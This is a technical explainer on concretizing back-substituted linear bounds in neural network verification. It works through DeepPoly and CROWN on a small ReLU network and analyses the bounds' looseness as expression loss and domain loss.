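# Concretization in neural network verification: evaluating back-substituted bounds over the known intervals of earlier layers

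## What does it mean to concretize a bound?

Neural network verification aims to prove mathematically that a network has some property for every input in a given set. Many of the verifiers that scale to large networks compute a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value, usually in two steps. First they find a linear expression in earlier neurons that is provably never below the neuron's value (for the upper bound) or never above it (for the lower bound). Then they concretize the expression, which means turning it into a number using the intervals already computed for those earlier neurons.

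### The verification question

*On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (Zelazny, Wu and colleagues, 2022) defines the verification problem as determining whether a network maps every input in a given set to an output in a set of acceptable outputs. The set of inputs is called the input region, and in most of this literature it is a box, meaning one interval per input variable. For an image classifier, the box typically contains every image made by changing each pixel of a given picture by at most some small ε, and the property to prove is that the label stays the same.

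There are too many possible inputs to check one by one. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* with MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so allowing even two values per pixel gives 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images. Exact methods exist, but finding the smallest perturbation that changes the label is NP-complete for the most common kind of network. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) note in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that Reluplex, an exact solver, can take several hours to find this perturbation for a network with 300 neurons.

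Bounding is an alternative that takes less computation. The requirement on the outputs is usually a linear inequality, for example that the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right class is below zero. A verifier can treat that difference as one more neuron at the end of the network and compute an upper bound on it over the input region. The bound does not need to equal the true maximum. In an example from Zelazny and colleagues, the output is allowed to reach 7 and its true maximum is 3, so proving that it never exceeds 5 is enough.

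If the computed bound lies on the wrong side of the threshold, either the network violates the property or the bound is too loose. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) write in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* that no conclusions can be drawn in this case. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, call methods that can leave the question unsettled in this way incomplete. A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Complete verifiers often use an incomplete bounding method to cut off branches of their search, so they also depend on the quality of the bounds.

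### Neurons and intervals

A network computes in layers. Each neuron multiplies the values of the previous layer by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. The sum is the neuron's pre-activation, and the function's output is its post-activation. The most common activation function in this literature is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The output layer usually has no activation function.

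Take a small network with two inputs, i₁ and i₂, each somewhere in [−1, 1]. Its first layer has two neurons with pre-activations

x₁ = i₁ + i₂ and x₂ = i₁ − i₂,

and post-activations y₁ = ReLU(x₁) and y₂ = ReLU(x₂). Interval arithmetic finds the range of a sum from the ranges of its terms. The largest value of x₁ is 1 + 1 = 2 and the smallest is −2. For x₂ the minus sign swaps the ends: the largest value is 1 − (−1) = 2, which uses the lower end of i₂. So both pre-activations have interval bounds [−2, 2], and since the ReLU cuts off everything below zero, both post-activations lie in [0, 2].

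Each of these intervals is exact on its own, but the range computed from them can be too wide when a later neuron combines them. Let x₃ = y₁ + y₂ be a neuron in the second layer. Interval arithmetic gives it the range [0, 4], but x₃ never exceeds 2. To reach 4, x₁ and x₂ would both have to equal 2. Since x₁ + x₂ = 2i₁, the first input i₁ would then have to be 2, which is outside its interval.

The box of a layer contains all combinations of values that respect each neuron's interval separately. The reachable set contains only the combinations that some input in the region produces. For x₁ and x₂, the box is a square with sides of length 4, while the reachable set is the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 2, which has half the area and excludes the square's corner (2, 2).

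### Symbolic bounds and the ReLU

A symbolic bound on a neuron is a linear expression in earlier neurons that, for every input in the region, is at least the neuron's value (an upper bound) or at most that value (a lower bound). It keeps some of the dependence that intervals lose. For example, interval arithmetic puts x₁ + x₂ in [−4, 4], but in terms of the inputs the sum is 2i₁, because i₂ cancels, so it lies in [−2, 2]. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) notes that, for weight matrices in general, bounds of this kind allow positive and negative entries to cancel, whereas interval propagation does not.

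Weighted sums are linear already, so a symbolic bound can pass through them without any error. The ReLU is the difficulty. Suppose a verifier has established that a pre-activation x lies in [l, u]. Then there are three cases:

- If u ≤ 0, the output is always 0.
- If l ≥ 0, the output is always x.
- If l < 0 < u, the output bends at zero somewhere inside the interval, and no single linear expression equals it.

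In the first two cases the neuron is stable, and a linear expression describes it exactly. In the third it is unstable, and the verifier encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

This pair of lines is the relaxation. The upper line joins (l, 0) and (u, u), the endpoints of the ReLU's graph on the interval. The lower line passes through the origin with slope α, called the lower slope.

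Singh and colleagues prove the inequality by treating negative and nonnegative x separately. For x < 0, the ReLU is 0, αx is at most 0, and the upper line is at least 0 because x ≥ l. For x ≥ 0, the ReLU is x, and αx is at most x. The upper line is at least x exactly when x(u − l) ≤ u(x − l). This simplifies to −xl ≤ −ul and, since −l is positive, to x ≤ u, which holds by assumption.

For the interval [−2, 2], the upper line is ½x + 1. Its worst error is at x = 0, where the line is 1 above the true output. In general, the worst error for an interval [l, u] is −ul/(u − l), which grows as the interval widens. For [−4, 4], it is 2.

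Two lower lines, one with slope 0 and one with slope 1, would together describe the ReLU more tightly than either alone. Singh and colleagues allow only one because, with two lower lines per neuron, an expression containing p unstable neurons with positive coefficients would have 2ᵖ ways to combine them into a lower bound. Any slope α in [0, 1] gives a valid lower line, and verifiers differ in how they choose α.

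A verifier needs intervals for neurons in the middle of the network, even when the question concerns only the output, because the upper line depends on l and u. It therefore works from front to back, bounding the pre-activations of each layer and using those bounds to build the layer's lines. Errors in one layer's bounds carry over to later layers. If an interval that should have been [0.1, 2] comes out as [−0.5, 2], a stable neuron is treated as unstable, and the verifier replaces an exact expression with two lines, the upper of which lies as much as 0.4 above the ReLU.

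### Back-substitution

Back-substitution starts from an expression for the neuron being bounded and replaces the neurons in it with their own symbolic bounds, layer by layer towards the input. For an upper bound, the verifier replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its upper bound, and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its lower bound. It uses the lower bound there because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. For example, −3y is largest when y is smallest. For a lower bound, the verifier makes the opposite choices.

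Let the small network have another second-layer neuron, x₄ = y₁ − y₂, and suppose the verifier wants an upper bound for it. The coefficient of y₁ is positive, so the upper line ½x₁ + 1 goes in. The coefficient of y₂ is negative, so the lower line αx₂ goes in:

x₄ ≤ ½x₁ + 1 − αx₂.

Singh and colleagues choose α = 0 for this interval, which makes the right-hand side ½x₁ + 1. Substituting x₁ = i₁ + i₂ loses no precision because it is an equation. The result is x₄ ≤ ½i₁ + ½i₂ + 1, which depends only on the inputs but is still an expression rather than a number.

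Back-substitution with such lines became known under two names, CROWN in the 2018 paper by Zhang and colleagues and DeepPoly in the 2019 paper by Singh and colleagues. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) treat both as representative algorithms of a family they call linear relaxation based perturbation analysis, or LiRPA. Paulsen and Wang (2022), in *LinSyn*, list "abstract interpretation in the polyhedral abstract domain" and "symbolic interval analysis" as further names for the same approach. DeepPoly and CROWN differ mostly in origin. Singh and colleagues come from program analysis and also guard against floating-point rounding errors, while Zhang and colleagues derive explicit formulas for the output bounds over balls around a given input.

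### The concretization formula

Let the upper symbolic bound be c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ + d, where each variable vⱼ has a known interval [lⱼ, uⱼ]. The variables may be inputs or neurons of some hidden layer. The largest value of the expression over the box is

d + Σ max(cⱼ, 0)·uⱼ + Σ min(cⱼ, 0)·lⱼ.

The two sums separate the coefficients by sign, so that positive coefficients multiply the upper ends of their variables' intervals and negative coefficients multiply the lower ends. Swapping uⱼ and lⱼ gives the minimum, which is needed for a lower bound. Both results are exact over the box because its variables vary independently, so all the terms can reach their extremes at the same time.

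For an example, take the box from a toy network in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025), with v₁ in [−2, 2] and v₂ in [−1, 3], and let the expression be 3v₁ − 2v₂ + 1. Its maximum is

1 + 3·2 + (−2)·(−1) = 9,

which it reaches at the corner (2, −1). Its minimum is 1 + 3·(−2) + (−2)·3 = −11, at the opposite corner. If v₁ and v₂ are inputs, these corners are real inputs and the expression does take both values. If they are hidden neurons, perhaps no input produces either corner, and 9 is then a valid upper bound that may be higher than it has to be.

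Authors differ slightly on which step they call concretization. Xu and colleagues use the word for the last step, when the expression contains only inputs and the verifier takes its minimum or maximum over the input region. Zelazny and colleagues also use it for earlier steps, because the verifier can substitute the known intervals at any layer and obtain a valid bound. Their usage is more helpful here because stopping at different layers gives different bounds, and stopping nearer the input often gives a tighter one.

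### Input regions that are not boxes

At a hidden layer the verifier normally has intervals and nothing else, so it concretizes over a box. At the input it may have a better description. A common one is a norm ball, the set of all inputs x whose distance from a given input x₀ is at most ε. The distance may be the largest change in any single coordinate (p = ∞), the ordinary Euclidean distance (p = 2), the sum of all the changes (p = 1), or another norm of the same type. Zhang and colleagues give a closed form for this case. With c for the vector of coefficients, the maximum of the expression c·x + d is

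c·x₀ + d + ε‖c‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The maximum over the ball is the value at the centre plus the radius times the dual norm of the coefficients, and the minimum is the value at the centre minus the same product. This follows from Hölder's inequality, since changing the input by δ changes c·x by at most ‖c‖_q ‖δ‖_p, and some δ with norm equal to the radius always attains that limit.

The toy region above is such a ball, with centre (0, 1), radius 2 and p = ∞. The expression 3v₁ − 2v₂ + 1 equals −1 at the centre. For p = ∞, the dual norm is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, 3 + 2 = 5, so the maximum is −1 + 2·5 = 9, as before. With the same centre and radius but Euclidean distance (p = 2), the dual norm is √13 and the maximum drops to about 6.2. With p = 1, the dual norm is the largest absolute coefficient, 3, and the maximum is 5.

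For some input regions, the minimum of a symbolic bound has no closed form and must be computed with a small algorithm. Xu and colleagues give one for text, where an attacker may replace at most δ words of a sentence with synonyms. The symbolic bound is linear in the vectors that represent the words, so each word contributes a separate term. The algorithm goes through the sentence word by word, recording the smallest total so far for each number of swaps up to δ. At each word, it compares keeping the original with using one swap on the synonym that has the smallest term. The smallest total at the end is the concrete lower bound.

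### An older meaning of the word

Concretization has another meaning in abstract interpretation, a general theory of program analysis that Patrick and Radhia Cousot formalized in the late 1970s. There, an abstract description represents a set of possible program states, and the concretization function, written γ, maps the description to that set. In the work of Singh and colleagues, the description consists of all the symbolic bounds and the intervals, and γ returns the set of all assignments of values to the neurons that satisfy every symbolic bound. Concretizing a bound in bound propagation instead produces a number.

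The two uses are related because each concretized bound gives one side of a box that encloses the set γ returns, which is the concretization in the older sense.

Singh and colleagues require this enclosure at every step, which can make the recorded interval wider than the ReLU's actual range. Suppose a pre-activation lies in [−2, 3] and the lower line is x itself (α = 1). They then record −2 as the lower end of the interval for the ReLU's output, although a ReLU never returns a negative number. The two lines alone allow values down to −2, so an interval starting at 0 would not enclose everything the symbolic bounds allow.

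## What number does each layer give during one back-substitution?

Back-substitution rewrites the same bound several times, and a verifier can concretize every version. Singh and colleagues provide a complete example network small enough to work through by hand. They report the bounds their method computes at the inputs. The numbers below for most of the hidden layers come from applying the concretization formula to the intermediate expressions.

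### The example network

The network has two inputs, two hidden layers and two outputs, and numbers all its variables in one sequence:

- The inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1].
- The first hidden layer has the pre-activations x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and x₄ = x₁ − x₂, and the post-activations x₅ = ReLU(x₃) and x₆ = ReLU(x₄).
- The second hidden layer has the pre-activations x₇ = x₅ + x₆ and x₈ = x₅ − x₆, and the post-activations x₉ = ReLU(x₇) and x₁₀ = ReLU(x₈).
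- The outputs are x₁₁ = x₉ + x₁₀ + 1 and x₁₂ = x₁₀.

The small network in the previous section is the first part of this one, with the variables renamed. The inputs i₁ and i₂ are now x₁ and x₂, the first-layer neurons are x₃ to x₆, and the second-layer sum and difference are x₇ and x₈.

As before, x₃ and x₄ lie in [−2, 2], so both neurons are unstable. Their relaxations are

0 ≤ x₅ ≤ 0.5x₃ + 1 and 0 ≤ x₆ ≤ 0.5x₄ + 1,

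and both post-activations lie in [0, 2].

### Bounding x₇ and x₈

The upper bound on x₇ starts as x₅ + x₆, the definition of x₇. Both coefficients are positive, so we replace x₅ and x₆ with the upper linear bounds of their ReLUs, which gives 0.5x₃ + 0.5x₄ + 2. When we then substitute the definitions of x₃ and x₄, the x₂ terms cancel, leaving x₁ + 2.

| Concretized over | Upper bound on x₇ | Number |
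|---|---|---|
| x₅, x₆ | x₅ + x₆ | 4 |
| x₃, x₄ | 0.5x₃ + 0.5x₄ + 2 | 4 |
| x₁, x₂ | x₁ + 2 | 3 |

The true maximum of x₇ is 2. If both ReLUs are active, x₇ equals 2x₁, and if only one is active, it equals x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂. All three expressions are at most 2. The step from (x₅, x₆) to (x₃, x₄) leaves the bound unchanged. The step to the inputs halves the remaining error because x₂ cancels, which separate intervals for x₃ and x₄ do not capture.

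The lower bound on x₇ is 0 at all three layers, so the verifier records x₇ in [0, 3]. The previous section derived x₅ − x₆, 0.5x₃ + 1 and 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 as upper bounds on x₈. All three evaluate to 2, which x₈ reaches when both inputs equal 1. The lower bounds all evaluate to −2, which x₈ also reaches. Back-substitution doesn't tighten the bounds on x₈ because they were exact from the start.

### Bounding x₁₁

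The lower bound of x₇ is not negative, so that neuron is stable and x₉ = x₇ exactly. The interval of x₈ is [−2, 2], so its ReLU gets the same kind of lines as before, 0 ≤ x₁₀ ≤ 0.5x₈ + 1. The post-activation intervals are [0, 3] for x₉ and [0, 2] for x₁₀.

The upper bound on x₁₁ can now travel back through both hidden layers:

| Concretized over | Upper bound on x₁₁ | Number |
|---|---|---|
| x₉, x₁₀ | x₉ + x₁₀ + 1 | 6 |
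| x₇, x₈ | x₇ + 0.5x₈ + 2 | 6 |
| x₅, x₆ | 1.5x₅ + 0.5x₆ + 2 | 6 |
| x₃, x₄ | 0.75x₃ + 0.25x₄ + 4 | 6 |
| x₁, x₂ | x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 4 | 5.5 |

The true maximum of x₁₁ is 5. When x₈ is positive, x₁₁ equals (x₅ + x₆) + (x₅ − x₆) + 1 = 2x₅ + 1, and x₅ is at most 2. Otherwise x₁₁ equals x₇ + 1, which is at most 3.

Only the last of the four substitutions improves the bound. The remaining 0.5 comes from the upper line for x₆, the ReLU of x₄. The last expression reaches 5.5 at the input (1, 1), where x₄ and x₆ are both 0. The upper line has the value 1 there, and x₆ has coefficient 0.5 when the line is substituted, so the line adds 0.5 to the bound.

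A solver that does more computation would not remove this error if it used the same lines. Kern and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, back-substitution gives the same bound as a linear programming solver (a general tool for maximizing a linear expression under linear constraints) applied to two lines per neuron. Adding all the recorded intervals as further constraints would not help in this example either, because the assignment x₁ = x₂ = 1, x₅ = 2, x₆ = 1, x₇ = 3, x₈ = 1, x₁₀ = 1.5 satisfies every line and every interval and gives x₁₁ = 5.5.

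### Comparing the two outputs

The property that Singh and colleagues want to prove is x₁₁ > x₁₂ for every input, meaning that the network always prefers the first class. The intervals of the outputs are [1, 5.5] and [0, 2]. They overlap, so they do not settle the question. The verifier therefore adds a variable x₁₃ = x₁₁ − x₁₂ and bounds it in the same way:

| Concretized over | Lower bound on x₁₃ | Number | Upper bound on x₁₃ | Number |
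|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁₁, x₁₂ | x₁₁ − x₁₂ | −1 | x₁₁ − x₁₂ | 5.5 |
| x₉, x₁₀ | x₉ + 1 | 1 | x₉ + 1 | 4 |
| x₇, x₈ | x₇ + 1 | 1 | x₇ + 1 | 4 |
| x₅, x₆ | x₅ + x₆ + 1 | 1 | x₅ + x₆ + 1 | 5 |
| x₃, x₄ | 1 | 1 | 0.5x₃ + 0.5x₄ + 3 | 5 |
| x₁, x₂ | 1 | 1 | x₁ + 3 | 4 |

One step of back-substitution is enough to prove the property, because x₁₀ appears in both outputs and cancels in their difference, which raises the lower bound from −1 to 1. Singh and colleagues report the interval [1, 4] at the inputs and conclude that the property holds.

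The upper bound is not needed for the proof, but unlike the bounds for x₇ and x₁₁, it rises from 4 to 5 before returning to 4. The interval [0, 3] recorded for x₇ was already computed by back-substituting to the inputs. Replacing x₇ with x₅ + x₆ loses that result until the expression reaches the inputs again.

### The procedure

Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, describe a version of back-substitution that produces a number at every layer. In pseudocode, for an upper bound:

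```
NUMBERS_PER_LAYER(c, d, v)
    # c·v + d is an upper bound on the target neuron
    # v holds the variables of one layer, with intervals [l, u]

    numbers ← empty list
    loop
        # concretize
        append  d + Σ max(cⱼ, 0)·uⱼ + Σ min(cⱼ, 0)·lⱼ  to numbers
        if v is the input: return numbers

        # take one step back
        if v holds post-activations:
            for each j:
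                aⱼ·x + tⱼ ← upper line of neuron j if cⱼ ≥ 0,
                            otherwise its lower line
                d  ← d + cⱼ·tⱼ
                cⱼ ← cⱼ·aⱼ
        else:                        # here v = W·v′ + b
            d ← d + c·b
            c ← c·W
        v ← the variables one step nearer the input
```

For x₁₁, the procedure starts with c = (1, 1) and d = 1 over (x₉, x₁₀). The second hidden layer's lines change these to c = (1, 0.5) and d = 2. Multiplying c by the weight matrix, whose rows are (1, 1) and (1, −1), gives (1.5, 0.5). The first hidden layer's lines then give c = (0.75, 0.25) and d = 4, and multiplying c by that layer's weight matrix gives (1, 0.5). The procedure returns the upper bounds 6, 6, 6, 6, 5.5. For a lower bound, it swaps the two lines and the two ends of each interval.

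Many descriptions concretize the bound only once, after the loop. Singh and colleagues compute their intervals this way, as do Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) in *Certified but Private*, which restates CROWN in matrix form for a system of cryptographic proofs. Müller and colleagues instead keep the smallest number in the list, as does *BernBRS* (2026), a verifier for networks with polynomial activation functions. This is safe because every number in the list is a valid upper bound.

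### Why the work starts at the input

The verifier works forward from the input because the lines that bound each ReLU depend on its neuron's interval. Computing each later interval requires a separate backward pass through the earlier layers, whose lines are already set. Zhong and colleagues describe this as "outer forward pass, inner backward pass".

For the example network, the order is:

1. Bound x₃ and x₄ over the inputs, then build the lines for x₅ and x₆.
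2. Run a backward pass for each of x₇ and x₈, then build the lines for x₉ and x₁₀.
3. Run backward passes for the outputs, or directly for the difference x₁₃.

The interval for each neuron must contain every value the neuron can reach. Suppose the verifier assumed that x₈ lies in [−1, 1], when it can reach 2. The upper line for its ReLU would be 0.5x₈ + 0.5, which equals 1.5 at x₈ = 2. The ReLU returns 2 there, so the line would not be an upper bound and any proof that relied on it would be invalid. An interval that is wider than necessary is still valid, but it can loosen later bounds. For example, interval arithmetic puts x₇ in [0, 4] rather than [0, 3], and the first two numbers for x₁₁ then become 7.

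The verifier stores each interval it computes. Singh and colleagues point out that this lets the later ReLU relaxation run in constant time. The procedure also uses the stored intervals when it concretizes at a hidden layer. Neurons in the same layer do not need one another's results, so their passes can run in parallel, as Müller and colleagues do on graphics processors.

It may look wasteful that every neuron starts its own pass. By the time the verifier reaches x₁₁, it has already expressed x₇ and x₈ in terms of the inputs, and it could insert those expressions into x₇ + 0.5x₈ + 2:

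(x₁ + 2) + 0.5(0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1) + 2 = 1.25x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 4.5.

This bound is valid, but its maximum is 6, compared with 5.5 for the fresh pass. The difference comes from x₆, which has coefficient 1 in x₇ and −0.5 in 0.5x₈. A fresh pass adds these to get 0.5 before it substitutes a line for x₆. The stored expressions were built separately, using the upper line of x₆ for x₇ and its lower line for x₈, so the two contributions cannot cancel.

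*Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) measures this kind of trade between speed and precision on 32 networks. Its ReuseCert method stores intermediate expressions from DeepPoly's back-substitution and reuses them at later layers. ReuseCert ran faster than DeepPoly on 24 of the networks, but its mean precision was 53%, compared with 74% for DeepPoly.

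### What each step costs

Suppose every layer has N neurons. Concretizing an expression takes N multiplications, because each coefficient is multiplied by one end of an interval. A step back through the ReLUs takes only slightly more computation, because each ReLU depends on only one pre-activation. A step back through a weight matrix takes N² multiplications, because each of the N old coefficients contributes to each of the N new ones. With 1,000 neurons per layer, that is a million multiplications, compared with a thousand for a concretization.

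Verifiers usually process all the neurons of a layer together. Müller and colleagues put the neurons' expressions in the rows of a matrix, so a step back through a weight matrix is a product of two matrices. That product takes on the order of N³ multiplications, while the ReLU step and concretizing all N expressions each take on the order of N². The ratio of concretization to back-substitution is therefore the same as for a single neuron. Concretizing at every layer, both before and after the activation, increases the number of multiplications by a fraction of about 2/N, or 0.2% for N = 1,000.

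The number of products grows with the square of the depth. A neuron in the second layer of weights needs one product to reach the input, a neuron in the third needs two, and so on, so n layers of weights need n(n − 1)/2 products. The example network has three such layers and needs three products, while a network with 20 would need 190. Lower bounds use different lines and need their own passes, which doubles the count. Müller et al. and Zhong et al. both give the total as O(n²N³). Stopping a pass before the input skips its remaining products, and products take up nearly all the running time.

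Runtime also depends on how a program carries out the products. Singh, Sarita and colleagues built a compiler, Neuton, that turns rules written for a single neuron into operations on whole layers. A literal translation of a substitution copies the coefficients and the bounds into a three-dimensional array, multiplies entry by entry and adds up the results. Neuton replaces this pattern with one matrix product. When its developers switched off this and similar rewrites, the runtime grew by a mean factor of 26.4.

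Convolutional layers, which are common in image classifiers, connect each neuron to only a small patch of the previous layer. In an example from Müller and colleagues, the expression for one neuron involves 18 of the 50 neurons one layer back and 32 of the 72 neurons two layers back. Back-substitution therefore starts with short expressions, which grow as it approaches the input. Müller and colleagues store only the coefficients inside the patch. They report that standard matrix routines, which don't exploit the zeros elsewhere, run out of memory on networks with about 170,000 neurons.

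## Why can a looser expression give a tighter number?

In the example network, back-substitution lowered the upper bound on x₇ from 4 to 3 and the upper bound on x₁₁ from 6 to 5.5, even though each replacement makes the expression larger or leaves it the same. Zelazny and colleagues note that the procedure may therefore look counterproductive, because each move to an earlier layer seems as if it should loosen the bound.

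Zelazny and colleagues answer that the number depends on both the expression and the intervals the verifier uses to concretize it. The intervals at an earlier layer may describe the possible values more exactly. The researchers call this a trade-off between looser expressions and more exact domains.

### Splitting the error in two

The chain of "less than or equal" steps is correct, but it compares the expressions' largest values over the inputs in the region. The verifier instead computes each expression's largest value over the box of the layer that the expression has reached, and that box changes with every step.

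For an upper bound on a single neuron, let

- T be the neuron's true maximum over the input region,
- eₖ be the expression after k steps back, where e₀ is the neuron's own definition,
- Mₖ be the maximum of eₖ over the reachable set of its layer,
- Bₖ be the maximum of eₖ over the box of its layer, which is the number that concretization gives.

The error of the bound is then

Bₖ − T = (Mₖ − T) + (Bₖ − Mₖ).

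The expression loss, Mₖ − T, is the error that would remain if the verifier could maximize over exactly the values the network produces. The domain loss, Bₖ − Mₖ, is the error added by maximizing over a box instead. These names are not standard, but *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) lists nearly the same two causes of loose bounds: dependencies that interval arithmetic ignores, and the over-approximation of activation functions.

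The expression loss never shrinks on the way back. To see why, run the network on any input in the region and evaluate eₖ on the resulting values. The next step picks each neuron's upper or lower bound by the sign of its coefficient, so it cannot lower the total, and eₖ₊₁ ≥ eₖ for this input. Now choose the input x* at which eₖ reaches its maximum:

Mₖ₊₁ ≥ eₖ₊₁(x*) ≥ eₖ(x*) = Mₖ.

Since e₀ is the neuron's value itself, M₀ = T, so the expression loss starts at 0 and never decreases. Singh and colleagues prove the inequality between successive expressions by induction, for all assignments of values that satisfy the symbolic bounds. Kern and colleagues also justify their final number by an invariant of the procedure. The argument holds only if each line is valid at the values the network produces. *GEAR* (2026), which describes an optimization solver built on the same kind of bound propagation,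 makes this condition explicit by stating that the final expression is valid for inputs whose intermediate values all lie within the recorded intervals.

The domain loss is never negative, because a layer's box contains its reachable set. It is zero at the inputs, because the reachable set there is the input region, which is a box. A bound concretized at the inputs therefore has only expression loss, while a bound concretized directly from the neuron's definition has only domain loss. A back-substitution step lowers the number exactly when the domain loss falls by more than the expression loss rises.

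### The two losses in the example network

The true maximum of x₇ is 2, and its bounds split as follows:

| Concretized over | B | M | Expression loss | Domain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₅, x₆ | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| x₃, x₄ | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁, x₂ | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The expression x₅ + x₆ equals x₇, so its maximum over the reachable set is 2. The ReLU step replaces it with 0.5x₃ + 0.5x₄ + 2, which equals x₁ + 2 for every input, so its maximum is 3.

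For x₁₁ the true maximum is 5:

| Concretized over | B | M | Expression loss | Domain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₉, x₁₀ | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| x₇, x₈ | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| x₅, x₆ | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| x₃, x₄ | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁, x₂ | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The second and third expressions, x₇ + 0.5x₈ + 2 and 1.5x₅ + 0.5x₆ + 2, are equal for every input. The third is a sum of ReLUs with positive coefficients plus a constant, so it is convex in the inputs and its maximum is at a corner of the input square. It equals 5 at (1, 1), 3 at (1, −1) and 2 at the other two corners. The last two expressions both equal x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 4, which has a maximum of 5.5.

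Most of this is not visible in B. For x₁₁, B stays at 6 for four rows, although in the fourth row half of the error now comes from the expression instead of the domain.

### What loosens the expression

Affine steps (weighted sums plus a constant) and stable ReLUs are exact, and Le and colleagues note that the same holds for convolutional layers. An expression can therefore pass through long stretches of a network without becoming looser.

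Suppose the first input of the example network lies in [1, 2] instead of [−1, 1]. Then x₃ and x₄ both lie in [0, 3], so both ReLUs are stable and x₇ = x₃ + x₄ = 2x₁, which is at most 4. Concretizing over x₅ and x₆ gives an upper bound of 6, as does concretizing over x₃ and x₄. Concretizing over the inputs gives exactly 4. The expression loss is 0 in all three cases, while the domain loss is 2, 2 and 0 respectively. When all neurons are stable, substituting back to the inputs always gives the true maximum.

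Only unstable neurons loosen the expression. When the verifier replaces such a neuron with a line, the expression's value at a given input grows by the neuron's absolute coefficient times the distance between the line and the ReLU at that input. These amounts add up over all the neurons replaced so far. At the input (1, 1), for example, the upper line for x₅ touches the ReLU, because x₃ = 2 is the upper end of its interval. The line for x₆ is 1 too high there, because x₄ = 0. The coefficient of x₆ in x₇ is 1, so the expression for x₇ is also 1 too high.

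No other input avoids this error. The line for x₅ is exact only at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the line for x₆ is exact only at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so no input makes both exact. The sum of the two lines is at least 1 above x₇ everywhere in the region. Zelazny and colleagues call such a bound detached because it never touches the function it bounds.

An expression can also become looser without any expression loss, because the loss depends only on maxima. The step from x₁₀ to x₈ replaces an unstable ReLU with the line 0.5x₈ + 1. At the input (0, 0), this raises the expression for x₁₁ from 1 to 2. At (1, 1), where x₁₁ has its maximum, x₈ = 2 and the line equals the ReLU, so the maximum stays at 5 and the expression loss at 0.

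### What makes the box inexact

The domain loss in the x₇ bounds comes from correlation between neurons. No input makes x₃ and x₄ both equal to 2, but their box includes that point. In terms of the inputs, 0.5x₃ + 0.5x₄ + 2 contains 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₂, which is always zero. The box in effect treats x₂ as 1 in the first term and −1 in the second, so the two add up to 1. This 1 is the whole domain loss at this layer, and it disappears when x₂ cancels in the next step.

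Interval arithmetic in general has this difficulty, known as the dependency problem. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) gives a short example in which x lies in [0, 1] and interval subtraction puts x − x in [−1, 1], although the result is always 0. The paper separately treats the wrapping effect, which is the accuracy lost when a box encloses a set that is not a box. For x₃ and x₄, both describe the same loss. Algebraically, x₂ occurs twice and the calculation treats the occurrences as independent. Geometrically, a square encloses the diamond of reachable values, and the expression is largest at a corner of the square that lies outside the diamond.

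The domain loss depends on the expression as well as the box. The expression x₅ + x₆ is largest at the corner (2, 2), which no input produces, and its domain loss is 2. Over the same box, x₈ = x₅ − x₆ is largest at (2, 0). The input (1, 1) produces those values, so the domain loss is 0 and further back-substitution cannot improve the bound.

When the variables are independent, there are also no dependencies for symbolic propagation to recover. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) discusses a program that only adds up its inputs. Symbolic propagation produces the sum of the input variables, and evaluating that sum is plain interval arithmetic.

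Besides correlation, the other cause of domain loss is an interval that is itself too wide. The recorded intervals for x₉ and x₁₀ are [0, 3] and [0, 2], so concretizing x₉ + x₁₀ + 1 gives an upper bound of 6. The exact maximum of both x₉ and x₁₀ is 2, and the input (1, 1) reaches both at once, so exact intervals would give the true maximum of 5. The domain loss of 1 comes entirely from the upper bound of 3, which x₉ inherited from x₇. That bound is too high because of the expression loss in the earlier back-substitution for x₇. An expression loss at one neuron can therefore become a domain loss at a later one.

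One step further back, at x₅ and x₆, both intervals are exact, but the domain loss is still 1. This loss comes from correlation, since 1.5x₅ + 0.5x₆ + 2 is largest at (2, 2), a corner that x₅ and x₆ cannot reach together. The step back removed the loss from the wide interval but added an equal loss from this corner.

Errors of this kind build up if a verifier uses interval arithmetic alone. *LipBaB* (2021), a paper on computing how strongly a ReLU network's output can react to input changes, describes how over-approximations accumulate from layer to layer because repeated variables are treated as independent. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) uses symbolic expressions in a forward pass and concretizes them only when a ReLU requires it. It proves that the resulting range always contains the true range and always lies within the one from interval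 arithmetic. But if that pass replaces both x₅ and x₆ with the interval [0, 2], it bounds x₇ by 4 again, because the connection to x₂ is lost. Lines keep that connection through an unstable neuron but introduce some expression loss.

Linear bounds preserve only part of the dependency between neurons. For example, suppose two separate neurons compute ReLU(x) for x in [−2, 2], and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true difference is always 0, but intervals give an upper bound of 2. Back-substitution replaces the first ReLU with 0.5x + 1 and the second with αx, which gives 1 + (0.5 − α)x. This equals 1 at x = 0 for every α, so the bound can't go below 1, and α = 0.5 achieves exactly 1. At that slope the x terms cancel, but the distance between the two lines remains as expression loss.

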